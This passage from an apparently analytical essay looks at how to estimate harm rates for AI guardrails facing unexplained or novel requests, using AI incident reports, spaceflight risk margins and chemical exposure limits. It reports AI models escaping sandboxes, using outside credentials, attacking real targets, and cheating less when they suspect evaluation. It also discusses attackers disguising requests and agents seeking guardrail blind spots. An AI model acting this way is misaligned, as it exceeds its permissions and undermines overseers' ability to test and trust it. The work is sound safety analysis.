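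A developer that stores its own transcripts can count uneventful cases too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security evaluations. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

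Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The difference comes almost entirely from the denominator, because the wider scan included many transcripts where such an incident was unlikely or impossible.

In all four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. An explanation that assumed a simulated network was therefore false. The estimated harm rate for that mistake would be the number of harmful runs divided by the number of all runs with the same hidden connection. The 9.2 million flagged transcripts are a poor substitute for that denominator, because the first stage flagged transcripts for signs as slight as a web address. All four evaluations came from one outside partner, so if the same misconfiguration caused all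 four incidents, an explanation-weighted rate would count them once.

### Outcomes that a filter hides

Even a complete log contains outcomes only for actions that somebody allowed. Courts have the same problem with bail, because they learn whether a defendant would abscond only if they release them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It matters for h because a guardrail has to judge every action that arrives, including the kinds that earlier filters stopped.

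Imagine that the engineers have a log of 1,000 unexplained actions. An earlier filter allowed 900 of them, and 9 did harm. The filter blocked the other 100. The observed harm rate is 1 percent, which is below the update script's flip point, but the blocked actions might all have been harmless or all harmful. If b is the share blocked, a is the harm rate among allowed actions, and x is the rate there would have been among the blocked ones, then

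h = (1 − b)a + bx

Since x is between 0 and 1, h is between (1 − b)a and (1 − b)a + b, which here means between 0.9 and 10.9 percent. The width of this range is b, the share of actions blocked, so collecting more actions under the same filter would not narrow it.

The engineers can raise the lower bound slightly if they believe the filter did no worse than chance, because x and h are then both at least 1 percent. The upper bound is harder to lower. The script passes only if h is below 1.8 percent, which requires x to be below 9 percent. For that, at least 92 of the 100 blocked actions would need to be false alarms.

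The engineers could estimate x by releasing some blocked actions at random. If such actions keep arriving, they would need about 32 harmless releases in a row to be 95 percent confident that x is below 9 percent, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. If x were really 30 percent, 32 releases would cause nearly ten harmful outcomes. Even if x were 5 percent, there would be about an 80 percent chance of at least one harmful outcome. Running the experiment on a copy of the booking system would do much less harm, though it can't reveal harm that depends on real patients receiving real messages.

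A person can judge the outcome of some blocked actions without releasing them. Anthropic's August report describes an agent that tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs in progress. People could tell that these commands were destructive without running them, because the explanation was known. Judgement is much less reliable for the blocked actions that matter to h, whose explanation was missing when they arrived.

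Anthropic drew its test set of 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody later questioned. In the August experiment, paid testers caught only 143 of the 1,053 planted commands. If employees were no more attentive, they would miss about six dangerous actions in seven, and those would enter the set only if someone flagged them afterwards.

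When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task, and the log records the outcome of that second attempt. Counting a harmless session as evidence that the blocked action was safe would therefore make an effective classifier look unnecessary.

### When the model changes

A company replaces its agent's model every few months, and a record built on the old model may not describe the new one. In one test, Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep an agent isolated. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1 percent (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Opus 5.5, another recent model, did so in 3.3 percent.

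The formula for blending a narrow class with a broad one gives a rough weight for the earlier models' record. The three models' rates average about 15 percent, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. That gives a K of about 2, so the earlier record should count for about as much as two observed cases from the new model. Three models are far too few for a reliable K, but the true K would have to be many times larger for the earlier record to outweigh a few dozen new cases.

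In this instance, relying on the old record would have made the guardrail too cautious. An old record can also make a guardrail not cautious enough, because an update can make some behaviour worse while improving the rest. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models.

How well an earlier model's record applies to a new model depends on what causes the harm. If the supplier's update script overwrites a table, it will do so whichever model runs it, so outcomes from the earlier model's runs are good evidence about the script. Using credentials from outside a sandbox is a choice the model makes, and the earlier model's choices are much weaker evidence of what the new one will do. Most unexplained cases probably involve both kinds of cause. The new model may also propose different actions, which would change the mix of unexplained cases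 even if each kind of action remained as dangerous as before.

Safeguards also change between versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the first version's safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, which would mean that most of the missing blocks were false alarms. Anyone who measured danger by counting blocks would wrongly conclude that requests had become less than half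 as dangerous.

Developers do reason from earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that experience with its previous models makes unknown severe misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Anthropic also supports this conclusion with evidence about training and an assessment of the new models themselves, and it lists sudden changes in behaviour with scale among the limitations. This is a reasonable use of an old record because it supports a judgement that something is unlikely, alongside fresh evidence, without requiring the old rate to hold for the new model.

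### Test records and deployment records

Tests avoid several of these problems. Testers know how many times they ran a test, and they can let a dangerous action go ahead because the damage is usually simulated. They can also deliberately hide the true explanation from a guardrail, count those cases and observe every outcome. The resulting rate applies to deployment only if the scenarios resemble real work and the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment.

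The second condition is now doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). At that rate, the model would not raise the possibility in only about 40 of 1,000 test runs. Even if all 40 were harmless, the upper bound on the harm rate for such runs would be about 7 percent, well above the 1.8 percent that matters for the script.

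A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect on behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a rate measured in tests for that effect.

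A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If Fable 5.2's ratio also held in the sandbox test, which nobody has shown, a rate of 3.1 percent under suspicion of a test would correspond to about 15 percent without that suspicion.

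This makes the improvement between versions harder to interpret. After the incident described next, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The competing explanations, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), were better training and awareness of being evaluated. An improvement from better training would probably carry over to the clinic, but one that depends on recognising a test might not.

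The incident occurred when AISI tested Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A clinic's agent works under very different conditions, so 21 percent is not a usable h for the update script. The incident does show that a test can do real harm and that a model's belief that it is in a test can be dangerously wrong.

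Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, invalidly, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because the model may be behaving well only because it suspects a test, so a low harm rate in tests should be trusted less than a high one.

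Deployment records avoid artificial scenarios but are distorted in other ways. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 80 percent came from agents with some apparent safeguard and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved. Any harm rate calculated from such a record reflects the agent, its safeguards and its supervisors together, and would be too low for an agent that works alone. The record also contains tests, since Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest-looking calls are security evaluations, and these can't be removed without knowing which calls they are. AISI says that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening, which may lead monitors to record harmful actions as harmless more often.

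## Base rates for unforeseen harm in spaceflight and chemical safety

Records of AI agents don't go back far, and most leave out the cases needed to estimate the catch-all harm rate h. Rocket engineers and toxicologists have dealt with similar gaps in their data for decades. NASA accounts for missing risks by applying a factor taken from earlier programmes to the risk it can calculate. Food safety authorities set exposure limits for untested substances using tests on chemicals with similar structures. Both methods draw on past cases, but neither simply averages them.

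### The risk that NASA's models leave out

Before a new spacecraft flies, engineers estimate its chance of failure with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of events that could end in an accident, estimate a probability for each, and add them up. A guardrail does much the same when it sums harm over the hypotheses it represents. *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019) suggests that estimating road deaths this way, by imagining every possible crash, might leave out quite a lot.

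NASA calls the risks that the list omits "unknown and underappreciated". A risk is unknown if nobody has thought of the accident, and underappreciated if people know of it but don't realise how serious it is. Only unknown risks belong to the catch-all. An underappreciated risk is like a represented hypothesis whose probability or harm rate is set too low. Both Space Shuttle disasters came from underappreciated risks. Challenger was destroyed because a booster's O-ring seals failed in the cold, and Columbia was lost because foam from the fuel tank had damaged the orbiter. Engineers already knew that the seals could fail this way and that foam could damage the orbiter.

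Volume 2 of NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014) describes a margin to cover both kinds. The safety threshold is the highest tolerable probability of loss from all causes when a system first flies. Engineers divide this threshold by the ratio of total risk to known risk, and the risk they calculate must be no more than the result. With a threshold of 1 percent and a ratio of 5, the calculated risk can be at most 0.2 percent.

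The margin is a best estimate of the missing risk. NASA sets its cost reserves more cautiously, aiming for 70 percent confidence that they will be enough, but it considers the missing risk too uncertain to justify a high-confidence figure.

For a guardrail, a factor of M would mean

P(harm) = M Σ pᵢhᵢ, so that uh = (M − 1) Σ pᵢhᵢ

Using a ratio assumes that unexplained danger is proportional to explained danger. NASA uses one because good safety work reduces both. After the Columbia accident, for example, crews began inspecting the orbiter in flight for foam damage, which also protected them against damage from micrometeoroids.

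### Reconstructing the actual risk

The factors come from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, in which Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett studied about 60 years of data. For the Shuttle, they started from a risk model that NASA engineers had built after the Columbia accident and then applied to every earlier flight, using the design of the time. With hindsight, the model gives a 1 in 12 risk of losing the crew on the first flight. To estimate what an analyst would have calculated without the lessons of the two accidents, one of them assigned much lower probabilities to the two failures responsible, which reduced the estimate to 1 in 42.

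Before the 25th shuttle flight, on which Challenger was lost, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown. Before the 87th flight, the ratio was about three.

These ratios assume a careful assessment, which nobody had made when the Shuttle first flew. In 1982, a consulting firm used engineering judgement to estimate the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Even multiplied by 5, those figures would have been 17 to 170 times too low. Benjamin and colleagues therefore restrict their factors to full-scope assessments whose results agree with experience of similar systems. If a guardrail's represented hypotheses are badly calibrated, there is no reason to think that a factor of 5 is enough.

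Most early rockets had no risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues compared failure rates early and late in each programme. They measured the rate by how many launches it took to reach ten failures. Atlas, an American rocket developed in a hurry early in the Cold War, had its first ten failures in 19 flights. They estimate that its total risk at the start was about three times its known risk. They put the ratio at about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were developed under extreme time pressure, and at about 1 for Delta, which replaced the unreliable parts of the earlier Thor rocket.

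The range for nuclear power is similar but based on much less data. By the end of 2012, three core-melt accidents had occurred in 15,080 reactor-years, about four times the rate that a major American safety study had predicted. Two of them happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, which is 10 times the predicted rate for that period. With only three accidents in total, the 95 percent interval around the factor of 4 runs from about 0.8 to 12.

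### Choosing a factor by resemblance

Benjamin and colleagues also reviewed the safety literature for conditions that increase the risk an analysis misses. Some concern the design, such as parts that interact in hidden ways, new technology, or a scale beyond the designers' experience. Others concern the organisation. For example, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team worked in metric units and another in imperial ones. Benjamin and colleagues particularly emphasise pressure to meet optimistic schedules and budgets. They cite an estimate, from one method for analysing human error, that a constant shortage of time makes mistakes five times as likely.

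NASA's handbook turns these conditions into suggested factors.

| Conditions | Factor | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk now level | 1 | Later flights of all four programmes |
| Mild time pressure, safety first, no significantly new technology | 2 | Delta |
| Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety | 3 | Atlas |
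| Significant time pressure and new technology or new integration, but safety first | 3 | The Shuttle as it would have been with its later improvements |
| The same, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety | 5 | The Shuttle, with informal support from nuclear power and human error |
| Extreme time pressure, schedule well ahead of safety, new technology | 10 | Molniya and Soyuz |

Engineers choose a reference class when they give a new programme the factor for the row it most resembles. Apart from the first row, each class rests mainly on a single programme, and one of those is a version of the Shuttle that never flew. Molniya and Soyuz made more than 1,500 launches, but they are one example of what extreme time pressure does to a programme. With one example per row, nobody can estimate how much programmes in the same row differ, which partial pooling requires. The factor of 2 for programmes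 like Delta is also a judgement, since the measured ratio was about 1. NASA acknowledges that the example is meant to illustrate a way of thinking, not to support particular values.

The ratio also changes as a programme matures. Benjamin and colleagues found that total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers tried to remove each fault as soon as it appeared. Youngblood and Dezfuli are less confident that this process eventually leaves only the modelled risks, because any modification can introduce new failure modes and some of the unmodelled risk may be inherent in the system. They recommend investigating every surprise, including harmless ones, since the faults behind both Shuttle accidents had shown up as anomalies on earlier flights. A guardrail's operators could likewise investigate unexplained actions that did no harm.

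A class that is too broad can hide this improvement. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 795 American launches from 1980 to 2015, of which 52 had launch vehicle errors. Design and process errors occurred at a fairly constant rate throughout. Go and colleagues think this is probably because the survey pooled dissimilar rockets, which their makers kept updating. AI agents, whose models change every few months, could show a similarly constant error rate even if each version became safer with use.

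### Estimating a first flight from earlier rockets

Because a new rocket has no flight record, Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, estimate its chance of failure from the first two flights of earlier new rockets. They include only developers with at least five successful launches, and count a significantly modified rocket as new. Of 151 such flights, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10, with 5th and 95th percentile bounds of 1 in 16 and 1 in 7.

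They then build a more specific estimate from the rocket's parts. In the same flights, upper-stage engines failed 3 times in 148 uses, or about 2 percent. If a rocket has two such engines, the chance that at least one fails is about 4 percent. Combining the failure rates of the engines, boosters, electronics, steering and separation systems gives a failure probability of 0.134 for a hypothetical two-stage rocket. This is higher than 1 in 10 because the rocket is more complex than average.

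The next step is to give credit for experience. They estimate that ten flights without a failure would lower 0.134 to 0.013. A part with a good record on other rockets can get some of that credit before the new rocket flies. In their example, proven boosters, upper-stage engines and some of the steering each get credit for five flights, which lowers the total to 0.089.

When no past case matches a request in every respect, the clinic's engineers could try this by combining records for the supplier, the tool and the type of data involved. However, dividing the records this way leaves very small samples. Cross and Vesely divide their 15 failures among seven kinds of part, none with more than three failures. For the upper-stage engines, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.4 to 6 percent. The calculation also assumes that the parts fail independently, whereas Benjamin and colleagues report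 that missing risks often involve complex interactions within a system. Cross and Vesely also caution that new technology may fail in ways not seen before.

To combine their estimate with a conventional risk assessment, they use

p = (1 − d)p₀ + dpₑ

where p₀ is the calculated risk, pₑ is the early-flight failure rate, and d is a weight that falls as a part earns credit. For an upper-stage engine with five flights' credit, d is 0.12. If a risk assessment gave the engine a failure probability of 0.001 (an invented figure), the combined estimate would be about 0.0033, most of it from the early-flight record.

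This has the same form as the guardrail's formula, with d in place of u and pₑ in place of h. But pₑ is a failure rate for all early flights, including those that failed for reasons a risk assessment would have covered, so it is closer to the harm rate for new kinds of action than to the rate for actions whose true explanation is missing from the guardrail.

The rocket records also show how much the reference class matters. Benjamin and colleagues found failures in 28 percent of the first five launches of rockets introduced since 1957. Cross and Vesely put the figure at 10 percent for the first two flights of new rockets from experienced developers since 1980. Go and colleagues' survey gives a 6.5 percent rate of launch vehicle errors.

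### The threshold of toxicological concern

Food contains many substances that nobody has tested for toxicity, including impurities and chemicals that leach from packaging. The threshold of toxicological concern is a daily exposure below which an untested substance is unlikely to do harm. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) explains how the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) applies it. Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, reports that EFSA's 2026 guidance on food additives incorporates the threshold approach.

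An assessor needs to know the substance's chemical structure and be able to estimate how much of it people consume. The assessor then uses a series of 33 questions, mostly about structure, to assign the substance to one of three classes named after the toxicologist G. M. Cramer. Class I contains simple structures that the body processes efficiently. Class III contains structures that give no strong reason to presume safety, or that suggest toxicity, and Class II lies between them.

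The limits come from a database of 613 chemicals and 2,941 "no-effect levels", the highest doses at which an animal study found no adverse effect. For each chemical, the compilers kept the most conservative level, based on the most sensitive species, sex and type of harm. They then took the 5th percentile of these levels within each class and divided it by 100, the standard factor for setting human limits from animal data.

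| Cramer class | Chemicals in the database | Limit per kilogram of body weight per day |
|---|---|---|
| I | 137 | 30 micrograms |
| II | 28 | 9 micrograms |
| III | 448 | 1.5 micrograms |

The Class III limit therefore corresponds to a 5th percentile of 150 micrograms. About one in 20 known chemicals in this class has a no-effect level below that, but the limit would exceed an untested substance's no-effect level only if that level were more than 100 times lower than the 5th percentile.

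*COSMOS next generation*, which describes software for applying the method, gives the example of sodium 1-naphthalenesulfonate, a substance used in contact with food. People consume about 0.35 micrograms of it per kilogram of body weight a day. The software puts it in Class III, where the limit is 1.5, so this use is not expected to be a safety risk. However, other programs classify substances of this type differently. If consumption were above the limit, EFSA's assessors would not conclude that the substance was harmful, but they would need another method, such as an assessment of that particular substance.

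A low percentile depends on very few chemicals. Class II has only 28, and 5% of 28 is 1.4. Because the class is so small, EFSA's scientists recommended in 2012 that assessors treat Class II substances as Class III, although a later expert workshop kept Class II. *Threshold of Toxicological Concern*, a study of certain carcinogens, does not calculate a limit from 18 Class I compounds because the 5th percentile would have depended on a single substance.

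The limits for the larger classes have held up fairly well on other data. *Application of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) in Food Safety* reports a check against 329 chemicals in EFSA's own database. For a 60-kilogram person, the original Class III limit is 90 micrograms a day, and the new data gave 87. The original Class I limit is 1,800, and the new data gave 1,000, with a 90 percent interval of 187 to 2,190.

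Regulators have also refined the classes. The FDA, the American food and drug regulator, now has a decision tree with six classes, each with its own limit. It released the tool in July 2025, according to the blog Daily Intake.

### Substances that the comparison does not cover

Toxicologists found some groups of substances too dangerous for the limit of their class and gave them lower limits. In Salmon's terms, they divided a class that was not homogeneous. Organophosphates, which include many pesticides, had a 5th percentile about ten times lower than that of other substances that harm the nervous system. EFSA's limit for them and the related carbamates is 0.3 micrograms. The limit for substances that may damage DNA or cause cancer is 0.0025 micrograms, 600 times lower than the Class III limit.

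EFSA allows no comparison for other groups of substances. The database does not cover metals, proteins, nanomaterials, radioactive substances or most inorganic chemicals. Steroids, substances that may build up in the body, and certain very potent carcinogens, such as those resembling aflatoxin, have properties that make a general limit unsafe.

EFSA revises the list as the evidence changes. It added organosilicon compounds because the database contained none, and it removed hydrazines after finding that only 2 of 57 would carry a cancer risk above one in a million at the strictest limit.

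EFSA also lets assessors use the method for mixtures with unidentified components, but only if they have enough information to rule out the excluded groups. They can then apply the strictest limit, the one for substances that may damage DNA, to all the unknown components together. When information is lacking, the method therefore gives either a lower limit or none.

### What carries over to AI requests

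NASA's multiplier is easy to apply to a guardrail, but it does not depend on u. The represented hypotheses about the clinic's update script contribute 0.0001 to the harm estimate, so even a factor of 10 only raises it to the threshold of 0.001, and the guardrail allows the script. It would also allow the script if u were 0.5 instead of 0.05. The multiplier adds almost no margin when all the represented explanations look harmless, even if they fit the evidence poorly.

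The multiplier can also be too large. For the server deletion, a factor of 5 raises the harm estimate from 3.2 percent to 16 percent, but even if every unexplained deletion did harm, the total would be only 10.7 percent. The excess makes sense only as a correction for underappreciated risks, meaning errors in the represented hypotheses. A guardrail might need that correction too, but it should estimate it separately from h.

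A percentile works better as a guide to h. With the beta distribution used earlier for blending classes of deletion (a mean of 4 percent and a typical difference of 4 points), about one kind in 20 has a harm rate above 12 percent. The percentile is taken from the upper end because high harm rates are the dangerous ones, as low no-effect levels are for chemicals. Using 12 percent for a kind with no record protects against most bad draws. However, if the new kind were a random draw, its expected rate would still be 4 percent, and the guardrail's threshold may already reflect how serious mistakes are. The stronger reason for using 12 percent is that the new kind may not be a random draw.

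The exclusion list seems to me the most useful of the three. A guardrail could keep a list of actions that it always refers to a person instead of using an average, such as switching off logging or using a tool absent from its records. EFSA's rule about the range of the database is harder to apply. A chemist can check whether a molecule contains silicon, but there is no comparable test for whether a request is unlike everything in a log.

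Chemical limits also restrict a dose, but an AI agent's action often has no equivalent. Engineers can sometimes create one, for example by letting the agent delete 20 files before it touches the other 20,000, but deleting a single wrong file can be enough to stop a program. The chemical and spaceflight data are also better than logs of AI actions. Laboratories deliberately tested the chemicals in the database and recorded harmless doses as well as harmful ones, and a failed launch is hard to miss. Logs of AI actions rarely come from such tests, and the failures in them are rarely as obvious.

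The largest difference is that nobody can change a molecule's answers to the Cramer questions without making a different molecule, while a request to an AI agent consists largely of what somebody chose to write. Its author can make a harmful script resemble the class with the best safety record, or make it so unfamiliar that none of the guardrail's hypotheses fits. A harm rate estimated from cases that nobody deliberately made hard to explain may be far too low for such requests.

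## Why a novel request may not resemble earlier unexplained ones

Applying the harm rate from past unexplained cases to a new case assumes that they are all exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrive makes no difference. Suppose the clinic's engineers have 50 unexplained actions on record and the supplier's update script arrives as number 51. If the 51 cases are exchangeable and five of them are harmful, each case, including the script, has a 5 in 51 chance of being one of the five. The engineers could then apply the past rate without knowing what caused any of the harm.

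Cases can be exchangeable without being independent. Hearing that one case did harm may raise the engineers' estimate for the others, as long as the increase is the same for each. But if the engineers learn that five of the 51 cases are harmful, but not which five, and they suspect the script more than the others because it asks for an administrator password, then they don't regard the cases as exchangeable, and the class rate is not their probability for the script. The reasons why the 51 cases lack an explanation may differ.

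### Rare, new and disguised requests

Some requests are rare but similar to earlier ones. When the clocks go back, one hour happens twice, so a script that moves appointments during that hour may create duplicates. The guardrail's hypotheses don't include this problem, but the log contains other date and time oddities, and this one will probably do about as much harm as they did.

Other requests are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike those from which the guardrail's hypotheses and records came. For example, the clinic connects its agent to the pharmacy for the first time, and the agent proposes to merge two lists of prescriptions. Every unexplained case in the log concerns appointments, where a mistake wastes someone's morning, so the log contains no evidence about how much harm a mistake with medicines would do.

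Finally, someone may have made a request hard to explain on purpose. A person who wants the clinic's patient records has a reason to disguise what a script is for. Here the explanation is missing because somebody intends harm, whereas with the clock change the missing explanation and the harm may be unrelated.

The past rate is a reasonable guide to the clock change, a poor guide to the prescriptions and possibly a very misleading guide to the disguised script. The guardrail may be unable to distinguish these cases, because in each one the evidence fits none of its hypotheses well.

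### How attackers change the mix

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack. Attacks go unexplained half the time, because their authors disguise them, and ordinary requests go unexplained once in 10,000. Out of 100 million requests, 10,000 are attacks, of which 5,000 are unexplained. Of the 99,990,000 ordinary requests, 9,999 are unexplained. Attacks are therefore 5,000 of the 14,999 unexplained requests, or about a third. An engineer who used the overall frequency of attacks for an unexplained request would be wrong by a factor of more than 3,300. In terms of odds, the calculation is

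odds of attack if unexplained = (1/9,999) × (0.5/0.0001) ≈ 0.5

The engineers can avoid this particular error by counting only unexplained cases. But the rate they get depends on how many attackers there are, how well they disguise their requests and how good the guardrail is, and all of these can change. Suppose that 60 percent of unexplained attacks do harm and 1 percent of unexplained ordinary requests do. (These rates are invented.)

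| Situation | Attacks among unexplained requests | Catch-all harm rate h |
|---|---|---|
| No attackers yet | 0% | 1% |
| As described above | 33% | 21% |
| Attackers disguise every attack successfully | 50% | 31% |
| Ten times as many attacks | 83% | 50% |
| Guardrail leaves a tenth as many ordinary requests unexplained | 83% | 50% |

The clinic allows the update script if h is below 1.8 percent. If it collected its records before it had any attackers, it would use an h of 1 percent and allow the script. With the right figure from any of the other rows, it would block the script.

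In the last row, h more than doubles even though the guardrail has improved. The guardrail now explains more of the ordinary requests, so those that remain unexplained are mostly attacks. The number of harmful unexplained requests hardly changes, falling from about 3,100 to 3,010 per 100 million. Anyone who upgrades a guardrail therefore has to estimate h again, even if the requests stay the same.

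An agent can cause the same kind of selection without any attacker. Suppose the guardrail badly underestimates the harm of one possible action in 1,000, and these actions finish the task fastest, perhaps because they skip a safety check. An agent that picks an action at random will pick a misjudged one 0.1 percent of the time. If it considers 100 candidates and takes the fastest one the guardrail permits, the chance rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 percent. With 1,000 candidates, it is 63 percent. Training the agent behind the same guardrail could have a similar effect, because the training would reward actions the guardrail permitted.

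In Bengio and colleagues' design, the guardrail may check an untrusted agent's proposals, but their safety theorem concerns whether training would produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The theorem does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and an agent searching for the fastest permitted action could find those mistakes.

### A bound for mild shifts

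If the mix of cases changes only a little, the past rate still limits the new one. Sort the past unexplained cases into kinds, and let sⱼ be the share of kind j and gⱼ the probability that a case of that kind does harm. The past rate is h = Σ sⱼgⱼ. Now let the shares change to s′ⱼ while each gⱼ stays the same. If no kind is more than r times as common among unexplained cases as before, then

h′ = Σ s′ⱼgⱼ ≤ Σ r sⱼgⱼ = rh

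So the new average harm is at most r times the old. In the table, a tenfold increase in attacks raises their share of unexplained requests from 33 to 83 percent, so r is 2.5. The bound is 2.5 × 20.7, or about 52 percent, and the actual rate is 50 percent. The two are close because attacks, whose share grew most, account for nearly all the harm.

For the clinic, a past rate of 0.6 percent would justify allowing the update script as long as r is below 3. Unlike re-estimating h, estimating r doesn't require the engineers to wait and see whether the new cases do harm, because they only have to count how many belong to each kind. But counts for rare kinds are unreliable. If a kind made up one of 100 earlier cases and two of the latest 100, the estimated ratio is 2, based on only three cases.

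A kind that has never occurred before has a past share of zero, so no finite r covers it. If such kinds make up a share v of the new unexplained cases, the best general bound is

h′ ≤ rh + v

because every one of them might do harm. With a past rate of 0.6 percent and an r of 2, the known kinds contribute at most 1.2 percent, which leaves room for 0.6 percent. If more than 6 in 1,000 of the new unexplained cases are of a new kind, the bound no longer shows that the script is safe enough.

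The engineers can make v look smaller by defining kinds broadly. If "changes to patient data" is a single kind, merging prescriptions doesn't count as new. But that kind used to contain only changes to appointments, so gⱼ won't stay the same and the bound fails. With very narrow kinds, gⱼ is more likely to be stable, but almost every new case belongs to a kind that nobody has seen.

### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

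There are no published harm rates for unexplained actions, but researchers have tested how well safety classifiers (models that label a prompt as harmful or harmless) perform on kinds of prompt absent from their training data.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they read them. Fomin scored the classifiers by the probability that they rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The score was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when Fomin held out a whole dataset at a time. The share of pairs ranked wrongly therefore rose from 4 to 88 in 1,000. Across four language models, the score fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

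Results varied widely around the average. Accuracy on one dataset fell from 94.5 to 69.1 percent, but on another only from 97.9 to 96.7 percent. The classifier built on one model caught 98.9 percent of a set of attacks on agents, while the classifier built on a smaller model caught none of them. Accuracy may fall partly because a classifier can learn to recognise a dataset instead of harm. Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, and a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6 percent of the time. Removing the shortcuts that were found made almost no difference, so Fomin does not claim to have shown that such shortcuts cause the drop.

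*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) reports a newer test, which left some types of attack out of a classifier's training data. The test used 5,441 generated prompts, about half of which contained a prompt injection, an instruction meant to override those of an application's developer. The classifier scored 100 percent on a random sample of prompts like those in its training data. With three types of attack missing from the training data, it scored 75.5 percent, compared with 66 percent for calling every prompt an attack. Adding 24 examples of two of the missing types raised accuracy on a test of those types from 66.7 to 96.5 percent. A kind of attack can thus stop being new quickly, but only after somebody has found and labelled some examples. The catch-all harm rate has to cover the cases that arrive before then.

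The largest drop appears in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which compared ten guardrail models. The model with the best overall accuracy classified 91.0 percent of public test prompts correctly, but only 33.8 percent of 145 prompts written for the study. The smallest drop among the ten was 6.5 percentage points. I would not attribute the whole difference to novelty, because the new prompts included a smaller share of harmless ones and many presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. They may therefore have been harder regardless of novelty.

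Other classifiers have done well on kinds of prompts that were not in their training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a small guardrail did about as well on three of four unseen risk topics as a version trained on them. On the fourth, copyright, its accuracy fell to 62.2 percent. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a classifier caught every example of one unseen attack strategy and missed 8 percent of the examples of the strategy that differed most from the rest.

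These experiments measure classifier mistakes, so none of the figures is an estimate of h. But a developer who inferred future accuracy from past accuracy in the same way would sometimes have been nearly right and sometimes badly wrong. The developer could not have predicted from the average drop which to expect for the next new kind.

### Can a guardrail tell that a request is new?

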